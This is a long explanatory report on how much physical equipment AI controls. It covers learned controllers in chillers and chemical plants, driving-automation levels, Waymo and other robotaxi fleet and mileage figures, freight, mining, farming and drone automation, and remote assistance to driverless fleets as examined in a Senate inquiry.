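# Counting AI control over vehicles, robots and industrial equipment

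## What does it mean for an AI to control a machine?

Automatic control means using a device or program to run a physical process so that nobody has to work it by hand. It is far older than artificial intelligence. Thermostats, lifts, autopilots and power stations depend on it, usually through rules that engineers wrote in advance. In recent years, companies have also begun using AI systems trained on data. The best-known example is the software in driverless taxis, and similar programs run the cooling plant of some large buildings.

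The extent of AI control over machines matters to a dispute in AI safety. Some argue that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could do little physical harm as long as few machines take orders from AI. Whether they are right depends partly on how many machines AI controls, and published counts depend on how their publishers define "machine", "AI" and "control".

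### The control loop

Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical equipment operational technology. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic unit of these systems, the control loop, in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of water in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator (a valve, a motor, a breaker, a switch) carries out the command and changes the process, and the sensor then measures the result. Loops can also be layered, with the output of one becoming the setpoint of the next one down. In a refinery or a power station, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers, each of which operates its own valves and motors.

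A conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer chose. A very common one is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the command u from the error e, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The command depends on the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The engineer tunes the three constants, and anyone with the formula and the readings can work out what the controller will do next.

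A learned controller replaces the formula with a model fitted to data. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tried on two real cooling plants. Every five minutes the program read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates. It generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings, and a group of neural networks predicted how much energy each would use and whether it would push any of 24 monitored quantities past its limit. The program discarded any combination predicted to breach a limit. Of the rest, it usually sent the plant the one predicted to use the least energy, but sometimes it tried one with less certain predictions to learn from the result. The team retrained the networks daily, and no engineer specified how the settings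 should vary with weather and load.

The two kinds of controller can overlap in practice. Luo and colleagues placed 59 constraints on the settings their networks could choose, which they worked out with the plant managers and Trane. Definitions of AI also vary widely. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with other governments in 2025. They class ladder logic, the long-established style of programming behind many assembly lines, as AI that does not use machine learning, although they aim the advice itself at machine learning and language models. By this wide definition, a great many ordinary factories have been under AI control for decades. For questions about misalignment, a narrower test is more useful, namely whether training produced the controller's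 behaviour, because nobody can work out trained behaviour by reading a rule.

### Three degrees of authority

Under advisory control, an AI recommends an action and a person decides. Under supervisory control, the AI sets targets that conventional controllers carry out. Under direct control, the AI commands the machine's movements.

An office building's cooling system can serve as an example. A chiller cools water, pumps send it through coils, and fans blow warm indoor air across them. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated such a building in Brisbane with a fixed chilled-water setpoint of 6.67 °C. The setpoint that used the least energy was about 7.75 °C when the cooling load was below 250 kilowatts and about 5.6 °C when it was above 400. Suppose it is a mild morning with a low load, and a model has learned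 to prefer 7.75 °C. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one valve in the compressor determines how strongly the chiller cools the water, and that a separately wired cut-out stops the compressor if the water nears freezing.

In the advisory version, "7.75 °C" appears on an operator's screen, and she can ignore it or type it into the building management system. If she enters it, a conventional controller moves the valve until the water temperature matches. In the supervisory version, the model itself enters 7.75 into the system. The conventional controller works as before, and the operator can still take over, but the setting takes effect without her approval. In the direct version, the model sends the valve a position, perhaps 40% open and then 43% a few seconds later, and the conventional controller is on standby or removed. The operator may have no temperature target to read, because a model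 trained to save energy can compute valve positions directly from sensor readings.

| Degree of authority | What the model sends | What moves the valve | What stands between the model and the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A suggested temperature, to a person | Conventional controller | Operator, conventional controller, interlock |
| Supervisory | A temperature setpoint | Conventional controller | Conventional controller, interlock |
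| Direct | A valve position | The model | Interlock, and any limits that engineers place on the model's output |

The cut-out is a safety interlock, a separate mechanism that blocks or stops an action outside fixed limits, whatever the controller commands. Refineries and chemical plants use an elaborate form called a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators. NIST notes that designers traditionally kept these systems physically apart from the ordinary controls, but some newer products let the two communicate or put both in one device. Either arrangement may give a fault or an intruder a path from one system to the other. Interlocks cover only hazards that somebody identified beforehand. The chiller's cut-out would not block a setpoint of 11 °C on a hot afternoon, because that setpoint would leave the building stuffy without endangering any equipment.

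A model's degree of control can change while the model and the machine stay the same. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators of a distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa, gives the owner's account of how a model took over this work. The owner, ENEOS Materials, trained the model on a simulator by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. For six months the model only recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted. The company then let the model control the valves directly, and in early 2022 it did so for 35 days without a manual takeover. Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout, and operators could return to the conventional system. Yokogawa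 (2023) claimed that the plant's formal adoption of the model was a world first for direct control by reinforcement learning. An inventory of the plant's equipment would have listed the same column and valves before and after the switch.

The term used for an AI's outputs may not show how much control it has. Luo and colleagues call their program's outputs "recommendations", but the building management system accepted them without an operator approving each one. The system checked every action and could alter it, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that control returned to the building's rule-based program when the AI had no safe action available, so the AI had supervisory control with a fallback. An operator who accepts every suggestion unread has also handed over the decision, even if the manual says otherwise. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that reliance on AI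 can reduce human oversight and weaken the skills needed to run equipment manually. Most of the industrial uses that the agencies list give AI less control, such as spotting anomalies or predicting when a part will need maintenance. A plant can therefore truthfully advertise its AI without having an AI-run machine, if that term means a machine whose movements or settings a learned controller chooses without a person approving each action.

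### The driving levels

Road vehicles have their own scale. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines levels from 0, no driving automation, to 5, full driving automation. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart from a public education campaign, describes the levels by what the person in the driver's seat has to do. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but at either level the person is still driving and must supervise constantly, even with their feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car never requires anyone to take over but works only under set conditions; the chart's example is a local driverless taxi. A Level 5 car can drive itself under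 all conditions.

The chart's main dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3, where the person stops being the driver. But a count of vehicles that need no driver at all has to start at Level 4.

SAE assigns the level to the feature engaged at a given moment, so a car with a Level 3 feature operates at a lower level much of the time. A count of such cars therefore shows how many can operate at Level 3, not how much they did. SAE also defines roles by how a feature is designed to be used, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still counts as the driver. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale. They found a gap between its terms and what its audience understands, but concluded that a clearly better replacement is hard to propose.

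The levels measure something different from the three degrees of authority. A Level 2 car with learned steering is under direct control, since the software turns the wheels and nobody approves each turn, but a human is supposed to supervise it constantly. A driverless taxi is also under direct control, but without that constant supervision. The two need separate columns because their combined total would be very large and mean little.

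### What the units hide

Publishers count control in machines, machine-hours, miles, trips or megawatts, and each unit leaves something out. A count of machines treats a robot that works three shifts the same as one in storage. Machine-hours correct for this, but an hour of waiting with the power on may count as much as an hour of lifting. Miles suit vehicles, but 1,000 cars driving 20 miles a day and 100 cars driving 200 miles a day both total 20,000 miles, and the total does not show how many of those miles the cars drove empty. A count of trips excludes empty driving and gives a ride across town the same weight as a ride around the block.

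Measuring in megawatts allows different kinds of equipment, such as batteries and chillers, to be added together. But a megawatt figure is often the total capacity of the connected equipment, and an AI may influence only a small part of that capacity. In the Brisbane simulations, Zhao and colleagues found that the part of the hourly cost a controller could affect was typically 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the part fixed by the building's cooling load. That result applies to a controller trying to keep people comfortable. One that ignored comfort could shift much more, up to switching the chiller off, so a study of misuse needs a different megawatt figure from an efficiency study.

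Totals also differ in whether they include machines that no longer run. NIST puts the working life of operational technology at around 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. If a vendor ships 1,000 learned controllers a year and each lasts 12 years, then after 20 years it can report 20,000 deployed, but 12,000 will still be in use. Only the second figure, the operational stock, describes what an AI could move today, though it also includes controllers whose owners have switched the AI function off.

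### Machines and points of decision

Suppose two warehouses have 1,000 robots each, and both report 1,000 machines. In the first, a single learned planner routes every robot, so one bad plan, intrusion or stop command affects all of them. In the second, each robot has its own controller and picks its own route, so a robot that goes wrong blocks only an aisle.

A third warehouse is harder to classify. Each of its 1,000 robots has its own controller, but all the controllers run identical copies of one trained model. The controllers make their minute-to-minute decisions separately, so no single command moves all the robots. But they share every flaw that training left in the model, and a faulty update from the supplier would spread to all of them. This warehouse's risks of accidents and misalignment may therefore be more like those of the first warehouse than the second, which a count of controllers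 would not show. If the planner in the first warehouse is an ordinary scheduling program that doesn't use machine learning, the number of AI-run machines there could be zero.

What counts as one machine is also partly a matter of choice. The program that Luo and colleagues tested sent up to a dozen settings at a time to a plant with several chillers, pumps and cooling towers. An analyst could count that plant as one machine or as a dozen, with one controller either way.

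A published count is therefore usable only if readers also know four things. The first is how many of the machines are in use, rather than merely shipped. The second is what share they make up of all such machines, since a few thousand vehicles can be a large part of one city's taxi trade but a trivial fraction of the world's cars. The third is whether the AI advises, sets targets or commands the movement. The fourth is who can interrupt the AI, how quickly, and what runs the machine afterwards. This fallback is easy to overlook, but a plant that has removed its conventional controls, or whose staff no longer know how to run it by hand, can turn the AI off only by stopping work.

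The AI at Yokkaichi directly controls one column with two valves, a negligible share of the chemical industry's equipment. It operates within rule-based limits, and the operators can stop it and return to their previous system.

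## How many vehicles run without a human driver or pilot?

Driverless taxis are the easiest AI-run machines to count, because they work on public roads and their operators must report crashes and defects to regulators. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest American fleet. In late 2026 it had 4,488 vehicles, served 15 metropolitan areas and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week. By the end of June its cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, which Waymo defines as miles without a human driver, either in the car or remote, including those driven empty.

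The cars also pass the narrower test for AI control, since training produced much of their behaviour. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the driving software as AI. According to Waymo, trained networks interpret the scene and propose a path, and a separate onboard layer checks the path before the car follows it. The software then steers and brakes without anyone approving the movement.

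### The mileage total

Waymo publishes its mileage on its Safety Impact Hub, a web page that compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, the hub counts 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. A crash comparison needs many miles in each city, and the hub leaves out Waymo's newer markets. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet by city. On 1 September Waymo had at least 3,800 cars, about 3,100 of them in the hub's five areas, so the hub omits the driving of nearly a fifth of the fleet.

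The total is also cumulative, starting in September 2020 according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). More than a third of the miles were added in the first half of 2026, so the quarterly increase is a better measure of current activity than the total.

The quarterly increases look flat before adjusting for the addition of Atlanta. Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, gives 170.7 million miles through December 2025 for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The total through March 2026 was 220.6 million, but by then Waymo (2026) had added Atlanta, with more than 5.4 million miles, so all of Atlanta's earlier driving entered the series in a single quarter. Subtracting Atlanta from both later totals gives a fairer comparison.

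| Total through | Published total (million miles) | Increase over the quarter | Increase without Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | | |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 49.9 | about 44.5 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 50.7 | about 47.5 |

The published increase was less than 2% larger than the previous quarter's, but within the same four areas it was about 7% larger. Even the 7% figure may understate Waymo's total growth, because the company was also opening in cities that the hub does not cover.

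An increase of 50.7 million miles in 13 weeks averages 3.9 million a week. This fits Waymo's own reports of over 4 million miles a week in March (Waymo, 2026) and "more than 4 million" again in June. Mileage could still have risen between the two reports, since a figure rounded this way can stay true for months while the fleet grows.

The press also repeats outdated round numbers. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reported in February 2026 that Waymo had passed 200 million miles. The company still used "more than 200 million" in August, and some press comparisons with Tesla repeated that figure in December, months after the hub's total had reached 271.3 million.

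### The weekly trip figure

The forecasting company FutureSearch has tracked Waymo's weekly paid trips using Waymo's announcements. They rose from 250,000 in April 2025 to more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. Waymo has not raised the figure since. Alphabet gave no weekly number on its July or October earnings calls, and on 17 November a Waymo spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million trips each week".

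Waymo can choose when to announce a figure like this, so eight months without a new one could mean that demand stalled or only that the company was waiting for a better milestone. Ride and mileage figures that California's Public Utilities Commission collects from driverless taxi companies help to distinguish the two. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed those figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, but only about 8% above the best weekly figure from April, 330,400.

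Two rough calculations put Waymo's national volume at about 540,000 and 630,000 trips a week. The first scales up from the 357,000 trips in California, assuming the state still had about two-thirds of the total, as it did in the spring. The second assumes that cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, which had a little over 2,100 of the 3,800 cars in the September breakdown. The 630,000 figure is probably too high, because newer cities tend to have fewer regular customers. FutureSearch, using other evidence, estimates 550,000 to 700,000. Waymo's "over half a million" is therefore likely to be true but out of date, and the number of trips has grown modestly since the spring.

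Herger's own estimate is much higher, at around 4 million trips a month, or more than 900,000 a week. He starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scales up by the number of cars. But according to the regulator's figures, all of California had only 1.53 million rides in its record month, so the 1.4 million is probably a statewide figure. With that change, the same method gives about 2.5 million trips a month, or 570,000 a week, in line with the other estimates.

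Counts of cities also vary. Herger gives 13 metropolitan areas in the article's introduction, lists 14 in its table and notes that the number is 15 if San José is counted separately. FutureSearch also gives 15, but for late October, after further openings. Service in a city can also be open to only some riders. Waymo (2026) reports that it had been taking riders in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa for months before October, when it let anyone there download the app and hail a car.

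### Why trips, miles and vehicles move apart

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California rides fell by 3% while its California mileage rose by 18%. Both figures can be right, because trips depend on four things:

trips = (vehicles × miles per vehicle × share of miles with a rider aboard) ÷ average length of a ride

The first two terms multiply to give total mileage. The other two changed sharply over the summer, as Hubbard's figures show.

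| California | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total miles | about 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Share with a rider aboard | 58.9% | 52.1% |
| Average ride | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |

Passengers took fewer but longer trips, so they travelled about 5% further in total. But of the roughly 5 million extra miles that the cars drove, more than 4 million were without passengers. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons: the fleet grew faster than demand in a weak July and August, cars were driving in areas that Waymo planned to open, and a pause in freeway driving may have left cars badly distributed. It isn't possible to tell from the data which mattered most.

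Mileage, including empty miles, is a better measure than trips of how much AI drives, because the software is steering a two-tonne vehicle through traffic whether or not anyone is in the back. An empty car may even be more worrying, as there is no passenger to notice odd behaviour and call for help. Trip counts suit investors, because empty miles earn nothing. The number of vehicles is the better measure of how much AI could drive at once.

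The number of vehicles can also stay the same when they stop driving. FutureSearch records that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 23 November because of storms and began gradually restarting it two days later. More than 1,200 cars there stopped carrying passengers in the meantime, but any count of the fleet would still include them.

### Recall filings as an outside check

Waymo does not regularly publish the size of its fleet, so the most useful counts come from safety recalls. US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and to state how many vehicles or pieces of equipment are potentially involved. For an ordinary carmaker, this number can be hard to relate to cars on the road, because customers scrap their cars or sell them abroad. Waymo's number should be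 easier to relate to its fleet, because the company owns its cars and knows what software each one runs.

The company still supplies the number in a recall filing, but it cannot wait for a round milestone as it can with a press release, and the regulator can investigate a false filing. The main difficulty is that a recall covers the vehicles with a particular defect, which may be only part of the fleet.

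| Recall | Vehicles | What the recall covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars with software from before a release of 7 November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars with software from before a release of 5 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars needing new weather-related limits |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | All of Waymo's driverless vehicles |

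The apparent rise from 1,212 Waymo vehicles in May 2025 to 3,067 in December exaggerates the fleet's growth, because the two recalls covered different software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the source of the May figure, concerns software that Waymo had begun replacing six months earlier, so it leaves out cars that entered service with the newer software. The December figure comes from itsrecalled's *Waymo 5th Generation Ads recalled over injury risk*, a copy of the federal notice, which concerns much more recent software.

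The later figures are more consistent. NHTSA recorded that all cars affected by the May 2026 recall had received an interim update by 20 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, covers only cars capable of driverless freeway travel, so its count of 3,871 is a minimum for the fleet. That count is higher than the total in Bloomberg's September breakdown, but most of Bloomberg's city figures are also minimums, such as "more than 1,200" for San Francisco.

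Waymo's November recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. This is the best available figure for the whole fleet. It is 16% higher than the June figure of 3,871, though some of the increase may come from cars that the June recall left out.

Other figures in the news can be mistaken for counts of the current fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report on the same two recalls, mentions a federal investigation into "nearly 3,000" Waymo vehicles, a third fewer than Waymo has now. The difference is probably because the investigation concerns a software update from late 2025, when the fleet was smaller.

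Waymo also estimated in the June filing that all 3,871 vehicles had the defect. The cars share any flaw in their software, as do the warehouse robots that run identical copies of one model.

### Six million miles a week

FutureSearch reports that Waymo's driverless mileage had risen to 6 million miles a week by 24 November 2026. Waymo itself gave only "more than 4 million" in its March and June statements, so the 6 million figure is second-hand and needs checking.

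California's data again provide a check on the figure of 6 million miles a week. The 33.3 million miles of the third quarter come to about 2.5 million a week, or about 170 miles a day for each of the roughly 2,100 cars Waymo had in the state. If all 4,488 vehicles in the November fleet drove that much, they would cover about 5.3 million miles a week. To reach 6 million, each car would have to average about 190 miles a day. That is plausible for a taxi that runs day and night, but it would have been difficult to sustain after 17 November, by which time Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. The 6 million figure is best treated as a high estimate, and 5 to 6 million is a reasonable range for the autumn.

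At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would drive 312 million miles in a year. All US vehicles together drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration, so Waymo's share would be a little under 0.01%. At 4 million miles a week the share would be about 0.006%, so the uncertainty about Waymo's weekly mileage barely affects the conclusion that AI drives a very small part of American traffic.

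Waymo's share of vehicles is smaller still, at 4,488 of the country's roughly 285 million registered vehicles, or about one in 63,000. Its share of miles is about six times larger because a driverless taxi covers up to 70,000 miles a year, while the average American vehicle covers less than 12,000. Counting vehicles alone would therefore understate how much of the driving AI does.

A national share also doesn't show how concentrated the fleet is. According to its 1 September figures, Waymo had more than 900 cars in a Los Angeles service area of roughly 120 square miles, or about seven per square mile. It had more than 500 in 350 square miles in Phoenix, or between one and two per square mile. Most of the country had none. These cars are therefore an everyday part of traffic in parts of a few cities, and a fault that stopped them all could block streets there without noticeably affecting national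 transport.

### Tesla's supervised and unsupervised miles

Counts of AI-driven miles have to record separately whether a human driver was present. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for example, steers, accelerates and brakes while the car's owner watches the road. Asianet Newsable describes it as driver assistance and reports Tesla's February 2026 claim that owners had driven more than 8 billion miles with it, about 30 times the total on Waymo's hub. Adding the two totals would give more than 8 billion "AI-driven" miles, about 3% of them from Waymo.

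Adding Tesla's miles to Waymo's would mix supervised driving with driverless driving. Tesla records the miles people drove with the software engaged, including those on which the owner prevented a mistake, so its total doesn't show how far the software could have driven by itself. The owner also decides when to engage the software and can steer by hand on a difficult road. A Waymo car has nobody in the driver's seat to do this.

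Supervised cars are still relevant to a study of AI control because a driver who is watching the road may need a second or more to react to a sudden swerve. If a faulty or malicious update caused one, supervision would reduce the harm but might not prevent it.

Tesla also operates a robotaxi service, but the evidence for it is thinner. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports a claim that Tesla made on 2 December 2026. Tesla did not say whether the 10 million miles included supervised rides or testing before paid rides began. Those miles could be a large share of the total, because the service started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, all supervised, and Tesla began running a few without supervision only in January 2026. Even if every mile were driverless, Waymo's fleet would cover the same distance in about two and a half weeks at its June rate.

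The size of Tesla's fleet is equally uncertain. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with sightings from volunteers, counted more than 1,300 vehicles. Sightings can show that a car has entered service, but they are poor evidence of when one has left. The count also seems high relative to the mileage. If 1,300 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars did in June, they would cover 10 million miles in under eight weeks, so either most of Tesla's cars joined recently or many of them drive little.

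Tesla's Cybercabs should be easier to classify than the rest of the fleet because they have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can drive in the ordinary way. Tesla was running them in Austin and Dallas at the time of the announcement. A separate count of Cybercabs and their miles would remove much of the ambiguity.

### Other robotaxi fleets

China has the other large fleets. Baidu, the search company, runs Apollo Go and reports its "fully driverless" rides separately from those with a safety operator. It reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, an average of nearly 240,000 a week. Waymo had 15 million rides in all of 2025, according to Waymo (2026), or about 290,000 a week. The two services therefore gave similar numbers of rides that year. Baidu's figure is too old to compare with Waymo's late 2026 volume.

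Pony.ai, a Chinese company listed in the United States, had 1,975 robotaxis on 30 June 2026, about half as many as Waymo's June recall covered. Its competitor WeRide had about 750 in the autumn of 2025. Fleet totals do not show how many cars were carrying passengers or whether some still had a safety operator aboard.

Amazon's Zoox, which uses a purpose-built vehicle without a steering wheel, listed 332 vehicles in a US recall in December 2025. As with Waymo, the recall figure may not match the number in passenger service, because test cars may run the same software.

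The figures for Waymo, Pony.ai and Tesla add up to almost 7,800 vehicles. With Baidu, WeRide and Zoox included, the world total is probably around 10,000, though the figures are from different dates and some of those cars are supervised. There are roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles in the world, so even 20,000 would be about one in 75,000.

### Freight trucks, mines and farms

Driverless trucks cover far fewer miles than driverless taxis. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025 and had reported 100,000 driverless miles by that October. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, drives that far in about four hours. Aurora's trucks use machine learning to perceive the road and plan their movements.

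Soon after Aurora launched its driverless trucks, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed. Aurora described this person as an observer who does not operate the truck. A mile driven this way is driverless if the term means that no human controls the truck, but not if it means that the driver's seat is empty. A count of driverless freight therefore needs two figures, one for miles without a human driving and another for miles without a human aboard. Kodiak, another American company, runs trucks with nobody aboard to haul sand in the oilfields of west Texas, but they use private roads, where there is less public reporting.

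Driverless trucks have been used in mines for much longer than robotaxis have been on the road. Komatsu put the first commercial fleet to work at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and Caterpillar and several Chinese companies now sell similar systems. By the mid-2020s, the number in use worldwide was in the low thousands, similar to the number of robotaxis. A large haul truck can carry more than 200 tonnes of rock, so mining would rank far ahead of taxis if measured by weight moved.

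Many of these trucks would not meet the test for a learned controller. In the established systems, dispatch software assigns each truck a route on a surveyed map, satellite positioning keeps it on that route, and radar or laser sensors stop it when there is an obstacle. Engineers wrote most of the rules these systems follow. Newer systems use trained networks to recognise obstacles, and some may also use them to plan paths. Suppliers generally don't count trucks with learned controllers separately, so the number of driverless haul trucks is reasonably well known, but the number under AI control in this narrower sense is not.

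Confusion is most likely in farming. Many tractors in rich countries can steer themselves along a line by satellite, but they usually have a conventional controller and a farmer in the cab, so they are neither driverless nor AI-run. Tractors that work with the cab empty are much more recent, and their cameras rely on trained networks to recognise people and obstacles. They work on private land, where no public register or mileage report covers them, and sales of autonomy kits would not show how often farmers run the tractors with nobody on board.

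A machine with a human driver can also contain an AI-run part. John Deere's See & Spray sprayer uses cameras and a trained network to distinguish weeds from crops and open individual nozzles over the weeds. The farmer may be driving, but the system works far too quickly for him to approve each spray. By the definition used for the chemical plant's valves, the nozzles are under direct AI control. A single sprayer might have dozens of these AI-controlled actuators, all of which a count of driverless vehicles would leave out.

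### Delivery drones and military drones

Delivery drones fly without a pilot at the controls, though a person usually supervises several of them remotely. Operators tend to publish the number of deliveries rather than the number of aircraft. Zipline, which began by carrying blood and medicines in Rwanda, passed 2 million deliveries in early 2026, and Alphabet's Wing had completed hundreds of thousands. These totals cover all deliveries since the services began, so they can't be used to tell how many aircraft are flying now.

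National drone registers don't give the number of drones that fly without a human pilot, because they generally include aircraft that people fly by hand. In drones that fly themselves, conventional autopilot software keeps the aircraft stable and flies it along a planned route, while trained networks may help it avoid obstacles or find a safe place to lower a package. The drone counts as AI-run only if those networks can change its path.

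Military drones have the weakest data of any category, and their count depends even more on how AI is defined. Missiles have steered themselves towards heat or radar signals for decades, using rules that engineers wrote. Some newer small attack drones use a camera and a trained vision model instead. Commonly, an operator flies the drone towards the target by radio and selects the target on a screen. Onboard software then tracks the target's image and steers the last few hundred metres, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. Once the software takes over, the operator may have no way to call off the attack.

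In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this kind by the end of the year, under a contract with the US defence department. That is more than all robotaxi fleets combined. But the figure counts deliveries, and these drones usually destroy themselves when they work, so a cumulative count can overstate the operational stock within weeks. An army that receives 3,000 drones a month and uses each within a month would receive 36,000 in a year but never have more than about 3,000 in stock.

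Ukraine makes millions of small drones each year, and most of them depend on a human pilot until impact. The share with learned guidance is uncertain, and there is no reliable public count of military drones that can steer themselves to a target. Armies have good reason to conceal how many they hold, and manufacturers have an incentive to advertise. Even when a guidance kit is known to have been delivered, that doesn't prove a soldier switched the feature on.

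## Who can overrule a driverless fleet, and how does it fail?

Several people and organisations have some authority over a driverless taxi. The onboard software drives, but remote assistants can advise it, and a small emergency team can do slightly more. The company chooses which software the cars run and where they may go, and regulators can withdraw permission to operate. Waymo is the best-documented example, because a Senate inquiry and four recalls in 2026 made public many details that companies normally keep private.

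### Remote assistance

In remote assistance, a distant human advises a driverless vehicle when it requests help, for example at an unusual road closure. This differs from remote driving, in which the human steers and brakes over a data link. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the truck company Aurora's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. If no assistant answers, the truck should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

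Waymo's system is similar. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not watch any car continuously. When the software meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a question to a shared pool of assistants, and one of them replies, usually within seconds. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others concern a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while it waits and can reject the answer. Waymo's letter to the Senate inquiry describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. This reverses the roles of advisory control, since the human suggests and the program decides.

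In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, which averages about 24,000 miles of driving every hour, or 340 for each assistant on duty. No assistant could supervise that much, so the software must have done nearly all of the driving alone.

The staffing figure is still consistent with frequent help. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could give up to 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate is probably much lower, but the number of staff alone can't establish it. The staffing figure also predates the fleet's growth to 4,488 cars.

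About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo reserves collisions, dealings with the police and other difficult cases for its Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States. This team also has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road, which is the closest Waymo comes to remote driving. A team member can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it reaches the shoulder. As of February, the team had used the tool only in training.

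Tesla gives its remote staff more authority. It told the inquiry in a letter that they may take direct control as a last resort, but only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. They can also change a car's destination or reboot its systems. Neither company describes a way for a remote worker to take over a car misbehaving at freeway speed.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

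These letters were replies to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who has long criticised the industry. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* contains the results.

The companies were fairly open about who their assistants are and what they may do. Only Waymo employs assistants outside the United States, and those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Most companies, though not Aurora or Tesla, also disclosed how long a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds one way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The other companies' averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

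Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Delay should matter less for advice, because the onboard software keeps avoiding collisions while it waits.

None of the seven companies would say how often their assistants intervene. Waymo also declined to disclose its internal rules or any incidents in which remote assistance had contributed to a crash or near miss, calling this information confidential. It argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. That objection is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and that figure would largely avoid the problem.

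The two sides also interpret the cars' response to a lost connection differently. Waymo and several other companies say their cars will find a safe place to pull over, and present this as evidence that the cars do not depend on people. Markey's office takes it as evidence that they do, since a car that has pulled over is no longer completing its journey. Both have a point, because a car may be able to stop safely without human help but still need it to get past whatever confused the software.

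All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is investigating the case. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

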